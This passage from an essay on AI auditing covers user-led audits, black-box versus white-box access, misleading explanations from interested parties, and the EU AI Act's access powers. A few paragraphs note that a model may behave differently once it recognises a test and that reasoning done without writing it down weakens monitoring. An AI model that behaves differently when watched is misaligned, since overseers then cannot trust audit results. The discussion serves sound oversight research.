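IndieLabel's predictions also have a base-rate problem. Suppose a user would disagree with Perspective about 100 comments in 1,000, and the software predicts the user's opinion correctly for 90% of comments. It would show about 90 real disagreements and 90 false ones. Unlike the pharmacist with her 702 features, the user can settle each case by reading the comment, which is a large advantage of auditing things that people can judge for themselves.

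When a participant disagrees with Perspective, Perspective isn't necessarily wrong. Participants were divided over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, and others thought it had no place in their community at all. An audit can show a developer that people disagree, but the developer still has to choose a policy. Seventeen participants are too few to show how common each view is.

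Later projects extend the idea to other systems. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) presents a tool for testing how a website's recommendations depend on personal attributes such as age. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets a community collect its members' ordinary conversations with language models and record what each person was trying to do and whether they thought it worked. This would help the hospital's nurses, who know what they needed from an answer, although a nurse who didn't notice a wrong dose would report that the answer had worked.

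*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes auditing tools designed with educators in Hawai'i, notes that companies often recruit user auditors through general crowdworking platforms, which may not yield the most useful results. The Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithmic auditing, argues that user audits shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate a system and build a case, and that this is a barrier for vulnerable communities. IndieLabel reduces that burden but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to persuade the developer to act on the reports. Lam told Stanford HAI that outsiders could audit systems without a company's cooperation, but would then have to rely on public pressure.

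### How much access auditors need

Auditors with black-box access can send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. They also want auditors to see what they call outside-the-box information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

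One argument is that no finite number of queries can rule out a fault. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model 1,000 questions, chosen at random from the kind the wards will ask, and every answer is safe. The true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, if the wards asked 2,000 questions a day, they would get about six unsafe answers daily. Even the 0.3% limit holds only if her questions are typical of the ones the wards will ask.

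Casper and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence. An auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If a classifier can't tell from the chatbot's activations which kind of user it is talking to, then the chatbot probably can't adapt to the difference. This is a good argument, but auditors may seldom be able to use it. The failure of one classifier doesn't prove that a better one would also fail. Chatbots also tend to pick up a lot about their users, as TalkTuner showed, so a classifier may often succeed. When it does, the auditor still doesn't know whether the information affects the answers, and has to compare outputs to find out.

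*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Querying works on any model, and the paper argues that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, a guarantee that circuit graphs and feature labels lack.

The guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Claude's unspoken belief that it was being evaluated makes this a realistic concern. Lindsey also gives reason to expect black-box methods to become less dependable, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and auditors can learn less from what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6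 Sol.

Prompting tools did best in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, but this may be only limited support for the black-box side. Some of those tools let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer or remove the chat formatting, and many public chat windows allow neither. Auditors may gain as much from full control over a model's input as from a view of its activations.

Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at the developer's offices. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

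### Explanations from an interested party

A developer might offer to explain the model instead of opening it to auditors. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this works only when both sides want the same thing. A company building a tool to detect skin cancer and the doctors who will use it both want it to work, so the company has good reason to provide helpful explanations. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has reason to give an explanation that is hard to challenge.

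A bank could give a misleading explanation of a loan decision without lying, because there is usually no single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard methods to the same prediction about one person's income, and the methods disagreed about which facts mattered most. They also tested explanations that tell applicants what change would have got them the loan, and found more than 100 different ones for each person in a set of German credit records. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would have been enough too. Providers can also manipulate explanations, and an outside examiner may not be able to tell.

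Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation properly could usually test the decisions directly, which would make the explanation redundant. For example, an examiner who suspects that postcodes affect decisions can change the postcode on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change.

Bordt and colleagues studied systems that make decisions from tables of facts about people, but their argument also applies to a language model's circuit graph, because the graph depends on its maker's choices. For example, a developer could publish an accurate graph for a prompt on which the model behaves well.

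Together, the two papers suggest that developers should give auditors access to the model, not just explanations of it. Auditors then have the same freedom as developers to choose among methods, and some auditors will want a dramatic finding as much as the developer wants a clean report. Fixing the question and the method in advance limits that freedom for both.

### The position at the end of 2026

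Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by evaluating the models itself or appointing independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means and tools, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, but it doesn't mention them. How much of a model's internals an evaluation can examine will therefore depend on what the Commission requests and whether the developer contests the request.

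Even with full access, the Commission's experts would not yet have a tool that could settle a case by itself. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

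This assessment comes from people with every reason to present the tools favourably, so an auditor should take it seriously.
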